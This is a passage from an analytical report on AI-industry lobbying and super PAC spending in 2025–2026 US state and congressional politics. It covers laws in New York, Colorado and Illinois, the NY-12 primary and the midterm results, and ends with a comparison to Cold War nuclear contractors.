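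Gounardes said in a press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), that the law had passed despite "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". He had an interest in making the opposition look formidable, and a total from state filings would be better evidence. Tech:NYC (2025), the local trade association, thanked Hochul and welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

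Hochul may have preferred California's text because lobbyists asked for it or because matching rules in two large states are easier to comply with. These reasons overlap, because companies had already helped shape SB 53. When Hochul copied it, the concessions they had won in Sacramento carried over to New York.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, concerned discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It applied to businesses that used these systems as well as the companies that built them, so many employers opposed it. Safety advocates concerned with catastrophic risk were not its main supporters.

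Polis had reservations from the start. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that legislators tried and failed to rewrite the act in 2025. They instead delayed its effective date from February to June 2026. Technology companies warned that its requirements would keep them from doing business in the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, and a bipartisan committee began working on a replacement.

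xAI's lawsuit against the act then added pressure. On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. LawFuel calls this the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law. The department argued that the act's provisions on diversity violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Three days later a judge approved a joint request to suspend enforcement, and the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce the act while its replacement was pending.

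The replacement, SB 26-189, passed the House by 57 to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect in January 2027. The main changes were these:

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "High-risk" AI systems | Automated systems that use personal data and materially influence an important decision |
| Duty of care to avoid discrimination | Yes, for developers and users | Removed |
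| Governance programmes and impact assessments | Broad duties | Largely replaced by notices to consumers |
| Rights after an unfavourable decision | Part of a wider set of duties | An explanation, correction of wrong data and review by a person |
| Exemptions for some federally regulated businesses | Yes, with conditions | Removed |

Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the removal of the duty of care, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) describes the other changes. The change in the last row goes against the general trend, because it extended the law to many businesses that the old act had exempted.

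Industry got most of what it wanted in Colorado, but published accounts attribute little of this to campaign money. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) credits the final design to the committee's report, which came out of long negotiations with both consumer groups and companies. Only seven legislators voted against the replacement, and some of the others may have preferred a weaker law to one the state had stopped defending.

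### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois moved in the opposite direction. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, began with much the same duties as the laws in California and New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists these as published safety practices, incident reports, confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections. Illinois then added a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which California had taken out.

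TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, opposed the audit clause. Its representative told a committee on 20 May that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The concern was reasonable, and a similar one had led the California committee to postpone audits until 2030. Illinois seems to have made a smaller concession. Particle News, an aggregator whose account needs confirmation, reports that an amendment delayed full implementation until 2028, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

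OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that SB 315 would affect most, both backed the bill, so the trade associations lacked their support. The House passed it unanimously and the Senate nearly unanimously, even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers.

OpenAI supported the Illinois audit bill less than a year after opposing a California law that did not require audits. It may have changed its position partly because the Illinois bill would add little beyond the audits themselves. By 2026, California's law already required OpenAI to publish a framework, and New York's soon would. The auditors would also judge OpenAI against commitments it had written itself. OpenAI had also supported a separate Illinois bill to shield developers from liability, and a company that fears lawsuits more than inspections could reasonably support both. OpenAI may also have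 concluded that some outside checking was justified.

### Bills that failed, and two that the developers supported

Florida Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI "bill of rights" that did not pass in 2026. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) does not attribute the failure to industry spending. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to help elect Representative Byron Donalds governor, although Donalds had signalled support for DeSantis's bill. Public First also ran advertisements for Donalds, praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption. In Utah, the visible pressure on the failed safety bill came from the White House.

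In California, OpenAI and Anthropic supported two bills on outside checks of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the nonprofit Fathom as the sponsor of SB 813, several safety organisations as supporters, and technology trade associations as opponents. As in Illinois, a count of industry money on the bill would have to put the leading developers and the trade associations on opposite sides.

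### Meta's super PACs

In September 2025, Meta launched the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC for state elections, to influence who would write the next round of state laws. The company told CIO Dive that legislators had introduced more than 1,100 AI bills that year and that the resulting patchwork could hinder innovation. Meta's second committee is called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California.

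Meta gave the first committee $45 million and the second $20 million, according to tax and state filings that Politico examined (Freeman 2026, *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates*). The first committee can operate in several states, although Freeman's headline assigns all the money to California. By the end of 2025 it had spent only about $329,000, mostly on polling, consultants and lawyers.

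Early in 2026 Meta added one committee for Republicans, Forge the Future Project, and one for Democrats, Making Our Tomorrow. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* points out that state races are relatively cheap, so such a sum could go a long way. Meta also joined Google in funding California Leads, a super PAC for legislative races in that state. Their known results were mixed:

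| State | Committee | Reported spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Forge the Future Project | More than $1.2 million on 12 Republicans | Kelly Hancock, who got the most help, lost his primary |
| Illinois | Making Our Tomorrow | About $750,000 on 4 Democrats | One won the nomination |
| California | Meta's own committee | $2.6 million on 5 Democrats for the legislature | At least 3 won seats |
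| California | California Leads, with Google | $17 million | Several Democrats won and at least 3 Republicans lost |

Meta, which was building three data centres in Texas, spent roughly $495,000 on Hancock's campaign for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, according to filings that Texas Scorecard examined. E&E News' *Tech cash flows to Texas lawmakers debating data centers* reports that the committee's other 11 candidates were running for the legislature. Hancock's defeat is poor evidence about the effect of AI money. KSAT's *Former state Sen. Don Huffines wins GOP primary for Texas comptroller* (2026) notes that Governor Greg Abbott had also spent millions on him, and that polls had shown his opponent well ahead for weeks.

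The Illinois result is similarly ambiguous. According to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*, a sports betting committee whose candidates won seven of ten races also backed Meta's three losing candidates, one of them a sitting legislator. The primaries were in March, before the legislature passed SB 315, but Meta's new candidates would not have taken office in time to vote on it even if they had all won.

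California offers the strongest evidence for the view that the money worked. The Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree* (2026) found that technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on state races and helped at least nine business-friendly Democrats reach the legislature. In one Assembly primary, the labour leader Ada Briceño said her own polls showed her comfortably ahead of a fellow Democrat, Mark Pulido. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million to attack her and promote him, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Two local cardrooms spent $500,000 to support her. Pulido advanced and won the seat.

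Not all of the $50 million was spent opposing AI rules. The largest group, Grow California, spent $24 million and was funded mainly by Larsen and the investor Tim Draper. Larsen wanted the state to stop all new data centres until it had more AI regulation. The two Meta-funded committees together spent about $20 million on legislative races, and California Leads denied promoting any particular issue.

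KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) found that the technology groups mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts. In California, two members of the same party can face each other in November, so the money could affect which Democrat won these seats, but not which party. Spending could also hurt the candidate it was meant to help. In a district north of San Francisco, Grow California's candidate was trailing after the election, and the political scientist David McCuan thought the early attacks had made the candidate's opponent better known.

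It is too early to know what Meta's spending will achieve. Eight of the nine new technology-backed Democrats have never served in the legislature, as KALW's *Tech money proves effective in state elections* (2026) pointed out, and some of them have promised guardrails on AI. Meta also seems to have become less enthusiastic about the spending during the year. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the two original committees returned $25 million to Meta in July and August, leaving $40 million of the $65 million. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them.

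### Whether money stopped the bills or softened them

None of these cases shows that spending by AI companies defeated a bill. The evidence that it weakened bills is stronger, especially in New York, where the legislature had passed a stricter text and the governor insisted on a weaker one. In California and New York, the companies needed to persuade only one person with a veto, which often costs less than persuading a legislature. Hochul and Newsom could also have reached the same view without the companies' influence.

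Meta's state committees began their main campaign spending in 2026, after California had enacted SB 53 and Hochul had agreed to her version of RAISE. The advertisements that spending paid for therefore could not have shaped either law, though lobbying or the fear of future attacks may have.

Agreement within the industry may matter more than how much it spends. Trade associations lost in Illinois when OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. One state does not prove this, and Illinois differed in other ways. Legislators there could point to two existing laws that had not driven developers away, and by the summer of 2026 AI safety had become more prominent since Newsom signed SB 53.

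| Bill | Stricter version | Pressure on record | What became law | Likely effect of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Annual audits from 2030 | OpenAI's opposition; its subpoenas to a sponsor | Published frameworks and incident reports, without audits | Probably softened it; cost unknown |
| New York RAISE Act | The text legislators passed in June 2025 | Technology lobbying, which a sponsor put at "millions" | A text close to California's, with 72-hour reporting and a new state office | Probably softened it, along with the governor's wish to match California |
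| Colorado AI Act | Duty of care and impact assessments | Industry warnings; lawsuit by xAI and the Justice Department | Notices, explanations and human review | Unclear; the lawsuit and the governor's doubts explain much of it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | TechNet's opposition; Meta's $750,000 in primaries | Audits kept, possibly with a delay | Failed to remove the audits |
| Florida AI bill of rights | DeSantis's proposal | No documented link to AI company spending | Nothing | Unknown |
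| Utah safety bill | The bill a House committee approved | White House letter | Nothing | No sign that it was decisive |

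## The 2026 congressional elections

Both AI networks did most of their election spending well before November. Leading the Future and Public First together put $50.7 million into the 2026 primaries, by Sledge's count of federal filings. They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate, Alex Bores of New York.

### Why both networks concentrated on primaries

In a district that reliably votes for one party, the primary effectively decides who wins the seat. Far fewer people vote in primaries than in November, so the same spending can have more effect there, as Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* pointed out in March. Retirements and redistricting had also left many seats without an incumbent. Voters often knew little about the candidates for these seats, and a few weeks of advertising could make one of them familiar.

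Leading the Future gave much the same explanation. It thought primary spending was better for making candidates known and shaping their approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. By June the network had put $23.5 million into dozens of contests across the country, according to OpenSecrets figures in KERA News (2026).

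Researchers disagreed about what the spending would achieve. Brian Roberts of the University of Texas at Austin told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the networks were spending on candidates who already agreed with them, to "elect kindred spirits". New members have little say over the agenda, so he expected the effect on policy to depend on which party won the House and which committees these members joined. Paul Jorgensen of the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley thought the money would change how members voted. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice expected it to affect even politicians who received none, because they might fear angering the industry.

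### Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

By the start of April, seven congressional candidates in Texas had received more than $2.8 million in support from the two networks. About $2 million of this came from American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm.

| Candidate | Network | Reported spending |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R) | Leading the Future | $747,000 |
| Tom Sell (R) | Leading the Future | $579,000 |
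| Jessica Steinmann (R) | Leading the Future | $511,000 |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Public First | Almost $480,000 |
| Alex Mealer (R) | Public First | $234,000 |
| Colin Allred (D) | Public First | Almost $150,000 |
| Jace Yarbrough (R) | Leading the Future | Almost $130,000 |

Gober, Steinmann and Yarbrough won their nominations, although Yarbrough got his only when his opponent withdrew from the runoff. American Mission paid for nearly half of all the advertising on Gober's behalf, so its spending probably mattered to his campaign. It took less of a risk on Sell, because it started spending only after he had won 40 percent in the first round, more than double any rival's share, and was the clear favourite in the runoff.

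Public First's choices did not always match its platform. Mealer told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and hoped to help write President Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state laws, which Public First opposes unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. Allred wanted to keep state rules, but his opponent, Julie Johnson, had also called for federal regulation of AI.

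In North Carolina, Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, against progressive challenger Nida Allam. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler wrote in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Foushee "sailed" to victory, but a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit called her win narrow. If it was narrow, this is one of the few races AI money may have decided.

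The two networks opposed each other in an Illinois House primary. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013. Public First's Jobs and Democracy spent about $1 million against him. Donna Miller, a county commissioner, won the nomination. The crypto super PAC Fairshake also spent more than $800,000 against another of her rivals, so it is hard to say how much Public First's spending affected the result.

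*AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) reported that both AI committees had opposed progressives who wanted relatively heavy regulation of technology. Public First therefore did not always support the candidate with the strictest position. Most of the nearly $20 million was crypto money. Fairshake alone spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who still won the Democratic nomination for the Senate.

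### How rarely the advertisements mentioned AI

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a study for the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns for and against congressional candidates. It found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Both networks instead adapted their messages to the party whose voters they wanted to reach. Leading the Future's money paid for Think Big to tell Utah Democrats that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA" and for American Mission to call Gober a "MAGA warrior".

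Public First's committees did the same in Texas, where one supported De La Cruz, a Republican, and the other supported Allred, a Democrat. None of the four advertisements mentioned AI.

The study covers online video, but reporters found the same pattern elsewhere. A television advertisement for Steinmann promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", back the police and make life more affordable. ArcaMax quoted another advertisement that praised the Oregon Democrat Val Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma".

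Leading the Future had an obvious reason to avoid the subject of AI, since polls showed that most voters distrusted it. Public First's silence is more surprising, because that distrust should have helped its candidates. It may have judged that other subjects would win more votes. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Blue Rose Research had surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39 issues.

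Candidates who won with such advertisements couldn't claim that voters had chosen them for their views on AI.

### New York's 12th district

The main exception was the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Bores, the state assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, promised to pursue similar rules in Congress. His main opponents were fellow assemblyman Micah Lasher, Kennedy family member Jack Schlossberg, and lawyer George Conway.

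Leading the Future attacked first, and by early March it had spent $1.95 million against Bores, while Public First had spent $602,208 supporting him. Both networks shared polls with Transformer, and each network's polls supported its own account of the race. The table's last column comes from PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026) and reflects a count that was 94 percent complete.

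| Candidate | Public First's poll, March | Leading the Future's poll, March | Result, 23 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasher | 19% | 6% | 39% |
| Bores | 20% | 11% | 35% |
| Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | 11% |
| Conway | 13% | 13% | 6% |

A poll for Conway's campaign also put Bores at 11 percent, which makes the lower figure a little more credible. Lasher did not lead in either network's poll, but prediction markets already gave him a large lead.

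Published totals for the race range from $21.3 million to more than $39 million, mostly because they count different groups:

| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $21.3 million | The two networks, from federal filings |
| NDTV Profit | About $23 million | The two networks: $8 million against Bores, $15 million for him |
| City & State | About $26 million | The two networks and a super PAC funded by Chris Larsen |
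| Rogelberg | $27 million | $8 million against Bores and $19 million from all groups favouring AI safety rules |
| Gothamist | More than $39 million | All outside groups |

The sources agree on about $8 million in spending against Bores. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, put the amount at just over $8.1 million. Subtracting that from Sledge's total leaves about $13.2 million for Public First, less than the usual figure of $15 million. The higher figure might include costs that do not count as independent expenditures.

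City & State (2026) used a Politico tally that put support for Bores at about $18 million by including spending by Larsen, the crypto billionaire. Gothamist's total also includes $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who funded a super PAC for Lasher, his former aide. The figures of about $8 million against Bores and $15 million for him therefore fairly summarize the two networks' spending, but not all the money in the race.

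Bores lost by 4,284 votes in the election-night count reported in *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026). Public First had spent roughly $420 for each of his 35,822 votes. It outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, but that was not enough to elect him.

It is harder to tell whether Leading the Future's $8 million changed the outcome. Bores lost by about four percentage points, so the attacks could have caused his defeat. But Lasher was the favourite and had Bloomberg's help, and he might have won by more if the AI companies had ignored the race.

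Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, argued that the attacks had helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash had brought him close to winning. Calvin is an ally of Bores on AI policy, and his explanation leaves out the $15 million or more spent in support of Bores during the same months. Both the attacks and the support probably made Bores better known.

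The result was a poor test of the popularity of AI rules, because voters who wanted stricter regulation could choose either man. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reported that he also supported a moratorium on building data centres. Leading the Future had kept the law's best-known author out of Congress, but the seat went to someone with similar views. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

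Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade association Chamber of Progress, thought both networks were also trying to influence other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future wanted to show them that it would attack anyone who led a push for AI rules without consulting the industry, and Public First that it would defend such people. Public First also hoped to say that it had elected a prominent champion of regulation, but Bores lost.

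One election can't show how many legislators quietly dropped a bill because of what happened to Bores. Doug Fiefia, at least, was not deterred. He attacked AI super PACs during his campaign for the Utah Senate, won his primary the same day Bores lost, and said he would keep working on AI policy.

### The Brockmans, Ron Conway and the Guardrails Alliance

Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate Bores's defeat. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that the group would continue to back candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

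Many OpenAI employees protested after the race, and in September Greg and Anna Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million. Greg Brockman said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at the company, according to Marketplace. The employees had influence over him that outside advocates lacked, because OpenAI depends on researchers who could easily find work elsewhere.

Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the network's named funders, distanced himself from it in mid-October. His spokesperson said he would not donate again, and he started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. Conway had given $500,000, so the super PACs lost little money, but his departure made it harder for the network to present itself as bipartisan. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

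In June, Democratic organisers founded the Guardrails Alliance, a second group opposing Leading the Future. The super PAC gets money from technology workers. It favours strict safety rules and workers' rights, and campaigns against what it regards as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. It had nearly $400,000 at the end of June, according to Axios.

The alliance later opposed Representative Jimmy Gomez in California and Aaron Flint, a Republican whom Leading the Future supported in Montana. Both lost. The alliance also spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who defeated Gomez. Two summaries of the same TechCrunch report differ on how much the attacks cost: UA.News gives more than $1 million for the two races together, while Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* gives more than $1 million for each.

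### The retreat from contested races

After the primaries, both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's article, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, mostly in safe seats.

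Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and unavoidable AI products. That fits the timing of the retreat, but there are other possible explanations. The parties spend so much on close general elections that a few hundred thousand dollars more has little effect. A network that wants allies in both parties also takes a risk by helping one of them win a seat that might decide control of Congress.

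Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank, nearly as much as the Brockmans had withheld, so a shortage of money does not explain the retreat.

The largest exception to the retreat was in South Carolina. On 16 September Leading the Future announced $2 million of advertising for Republican Senate candidates there and in Louisiana, Mississippi and South Dakota. All four seats might have looked safe in an ordinary year. As Senator Darline Graham's position in South Carolina weakened, American Mission and Building the Future (a new super PAC closely linked to the network) spent $4.8 million to help her keep the seat. NDTV Profit gives $4.1 million, which may be an earlier count.

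Graham received 46.5 percent of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, and no Democrat had represented it in the Senate for more than two decades. Brad Carson of Public First concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you".

The defeat shows that $4.8 million was not enough for her to win, but it is weak evidence that the AI money hurt her. A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Republicans without any AI money also lost in other states that night.

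### The November results

The usual comparison of the two networks comes from the Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |
| Share elected | 85 to 90 percent | 59 percent |

News organisations had not yet called the races of two candidates backed by Leading the Future, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith of Mississippi. If both won, the network's total would be 43.

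A high win rate can be almost meaningless as a measure of a group's influence when most of its candidates were already likely to win. A group that supports 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning, and eight who each have an even chance, should expect 42 winners even if its advertising has no effect. About that many of Leading the Future's candidates won, and the group had spread its money widely, including to many candidates in safe seats.

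The close races are more informative, though there were few of them. American Mission spent more than $500,000 each on Graham, Flint and Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, and all three lost. Leading the Future did better with Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who held a fiercely contested seat after receiving more than $300,000 of help in the primaries. But Moskowitz ran in a very good year for Democrats, and the other three were Republicans. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

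Public First's best-known winners, Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, had both written AI laws. Rutinel was an architect of Colorado's original AI Act and made his record on AI central to his campaign for Congress. Wiener wrote California's SB 53. Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News. Support for AI regulation did not prevent either man from being elected, but the same national mood that hurt Public First's Republicans probably helped them.

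Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is an overstatement, because at least 41 of the industry network's candidates won that night, though its riskier bets went badly.

### Which network spent more

Public First's larger total deserves some caution because the group supplied it and outsiders can't check all of it. Federal filings suggest that Leading the Future spent more in the primaries. UA.News puts Leading the Future's primary spending at $27.38 million. Subtracting that from Sledge's figure of $50.7 million for both networks leaves about $23.3 million for Public First.

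The networks' own totals add up to at least $117 million, far more than the direct election spending in federal records. White's tracker, which Stan cites, counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future spent about $37 million on the primaries and general election, including roughly $10 million on the general. The other $17 million or so of its $54 million went elsewhere, partly to state races such as the Florida governor's election. Public First's $63 million might include the nonprofit's issue advertising, staff costs and gifts to other committees.

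An earlier count by Transformer also found that supporters of stricter rules had spent more, nearly $28 million against $22 million by late June. But it included all groups that favoured safety rules, not just Public First. On the public record, then, the two networks spent fairly similar amounts directly on congressional candidates. Public First's larger total may be correct, but it depends on money that federal filings don't link to particular races.

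Koltai attributes the $125 million figure to federal filings, but Leading the Future announced it in January, and it apparently included pledges. Actual receipts were probably nearer $87 million, since the main super PAC had paid out about $52 million and the network had $34 million left in October.

### Candidates who disagreed with their supporters

Political spending can help elect a candidate without securing the policy the funders want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but Donalds publicly supported state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed. Public First had also advertised for him, so he had little obligation to either group.

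McAdams, who won his Utah seat, was another of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries. He called for "federal guardrails" to make AI development careful and transparent, and said the technology "could also destroy our kids". This did not necessarily contradict the network's position, since it says it supports a national framework, but its donors might dislike the rules McAdams has in mind. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support, was closer to the network's usual message. He expressed concerns about AI but stressed "American innovation and competitiveness".

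A politician who disagrees with a donor might still take its calls. That access can help a company stop a bill or change a few words in it, since a federal law has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

### What voters told the exit polls

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In an NBC poll in March, 57 percent had said its risks outweighed its benefits. The questions differed, so the increase is only a rough sign that opinion had become more negative.

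The exit poll also found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their decision. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports figures of 65 percent among Democrats and 39 percent among Republicans.

This seems to conflict with the Blue Rose survey, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. AI probably became more prominent between June and November, a period that included the Hugging Face break-in and growing opposition to data centres. The two surveys also measured different things. A voter who is asked about AI alone can call it a major factor without caring about it more than prices or health care, whereas a voter who ranks issues has to compare them.

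The result is also harder to interpret because it combines AI with data centres. A person may oppose a data centre because of noise, water use or electricity bills and have no opinion on how a frontier developer should test its models. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. Those votes are good evidence of strong local opposition, but much weaker evidence about support for audits or incident reports.

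Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expected members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of AI money. The exit poll gives them some reason to fear voters. But a member who opposes a local data centre might satisfy most of those voters even if they then vote for a weak federal safety law.

### Elon Musk and Fairshake

The AI networks were large for single-issue groups but small compared with the biggest spenders of 2026. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, nearly four times the two networks' combined total. The Straits Times reported that $205 million of this went to help Ken Paxton in the U.S. Senate race in Texas, which he lost to James Talarico.

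Fairshake spent $166 million, about three times as much as Leading the Future. The crypto industry spent $64 million opposing Sherrod Brown in Ohio, compared with the $40 million Defend American Jobs spent to help his opponent in 2024, but Brown won and returned to the Senate. His win was a setback for both Fairshake and Leading the Future, which had borrowed Fairshake's strategy. It also suggests that Ohio's politics in 2024 contributed a good deal to his earlier defeat.

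Not all the expensive campaigns failed. Wealthy opponents of a proposed tax on California's billionaires outspent its supporters by about 250 to 1, and on election night the measure appeared headed for defeat.

AI investors also gave far more to politics overall than to Leading the Future. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in total, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller and colleagues. The Brockmans gave $50 million, twice their donation to the network. Much of that money went to general party politics and had no stated connection with AI rules. It could still have bought the donors goodwill in Washington, but spending totals for AI super PACs don't include it.

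### Plans since the election

Leading the Future intends to spend again in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News, and has $20 million left to start with. Fairshake has also promised to return. The Guardrails Alliance plans to oppose candidates the AI industry supports. Carson expects AI safety to be a litmus test in 2028 that will push politicians in both parties to take a critical position on technology.

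Some Democrats want to act sooner. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for the new Congress to begin with a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Both measures go well beyond the disclosure and audit rules in most of the bills that Public First and Leading the Future had fought over.

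## How the AI industry's position differs from that of the nuclear contractors

A pause on advanced AI development would need a new federal law, and so would most of what safety advocates wanted from the Congress elected in November 2026. Opponents of nuclear weapons during the Cold War often had an easier task. The Pentagon could not buy a missile unless Congress funded it, so a campaign could win by getting a spending bill defeated or an item removed from it. AI developers build with private money, so they can continue if Congress does nothing.

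| | Nuclear contractors, 1960s to 1980s | AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main customer | The US government | Businesses and consumers |
| Who decides whether to build | The president, the Pentagon and Congress | The company and its investors |
| What they need from Congress | Money every year | No new restrictions, and ideally an end to state ones |
| Local effect | Factory jobs in many districts | Data centres that many neighbours oppose |
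| Unity | Rivals for contracts with a shared interest in a large budget | Divided over safety rules and chip exports |
| Election money | PAC gifts with legal limits | Super PAC spending without limits |
| Employees | Often had jobs at stake in a weapon | Can leave for a rival developer |

### Blocking a weapon and passing a law

President Reagan's missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), had cost $5 billion by 1986 and needed more every year, which gave its opponents regular chances to attack it. The Los Angeles Times mentions three Senate votes on budget cuts in 1984 and 1985. In June 1985 the House voted on an amendment to cut the programme's budget from $2.5 billion to $2.1 billion and restrict projects that might violate the ABM Treaty. Contractors' PACs gave heavily to the members who controlled the budget. Dan Quayle, who chaired a Senate subcommittee on defence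 purchases, received $43,700, and Joseph Addabbo, who chaired the House subcommittee on defence spending, received $31,650.

The difficulty of passing legislation hurts nuclear contractors seeking funding but helps AI developers avoid regulation. Suppose a proposal has an independent, even chance of passing each of four stages: a House committee, the full House, the Senate and the president. It becomes law one time in 16, whether it funds a contractor's missile or requires the audits of AI models that an advocate wants. If it fails, the contractor has no missile to build, but the developer can still release its model without an audit. Real odds are neither equal nor independent, and Congress usually funded the weapons that presidents requested.

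The yearly vote also had a disadvantage for the campaigners, because a victory might not last. Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber, for example, but Reagan revived it. A federal AI safety law would stay in force unless Congress repealed it, and the industry would have to get the repeal bill through all four stages. Advocates therefore have more to gain from a single success than the arms control movement did, although that success is harder to achieve.

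On preemption, the AI industry needs Congress to pass legislation, as the nuclear contractors once did. Safety advocates and their allies only have to block it, as they did with the moratorium in July 2025. Advocates can therefore expect to achieve more with the same budget by defending state laws than by seeking a federal one.

Arms control campaigners also usually had more warning than AI safety advocates do. They could see from the defence budget which weapons the Pentagon wanted, often years before it deployed them. AI developers don't have to publish a list of the models they intend to train, so advocates may learn about a dangerous capability only after a company has built it.

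### One customer or many

In fiscal 1981, the Pentagon paid its 100 largest contractors more than a tenth of the federal budget, according to Multinational Monitor. A later Center for Public Integrity study of companies with a stake in nuclear weapons found that Lockheed and Northrop Grumman got at least 80 percent of their revenue from federal contracts.

The nuclear contractors depended more on the Pentagon than on nuclear weapons. That is still true, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, whose *Premeditated* (2026) estimates that nuclear work brought in 6 percent of Lockheed Martin's revenue in 2025, 7.6 percent of Northrop Grumman's and 0.7 percent of Boeing's. A contractor that lost one nuclear programme could hope for a contract to build a different weapon. The government could therefore compensate it with other work, which made arms control easier to accept.

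A frontier developer sells to thousands of businesses and millions of individuals. Advocates can't stop a model by persuading one buyer, and a business that gives up one developer's product may switch to another's. There is also no obvious way to compensate a company for a limit on its main product. Safety advocates will probably face stronger resistance to a pause than to disclosure rules, which leave the product on sale.

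### Weapons plants and data centres

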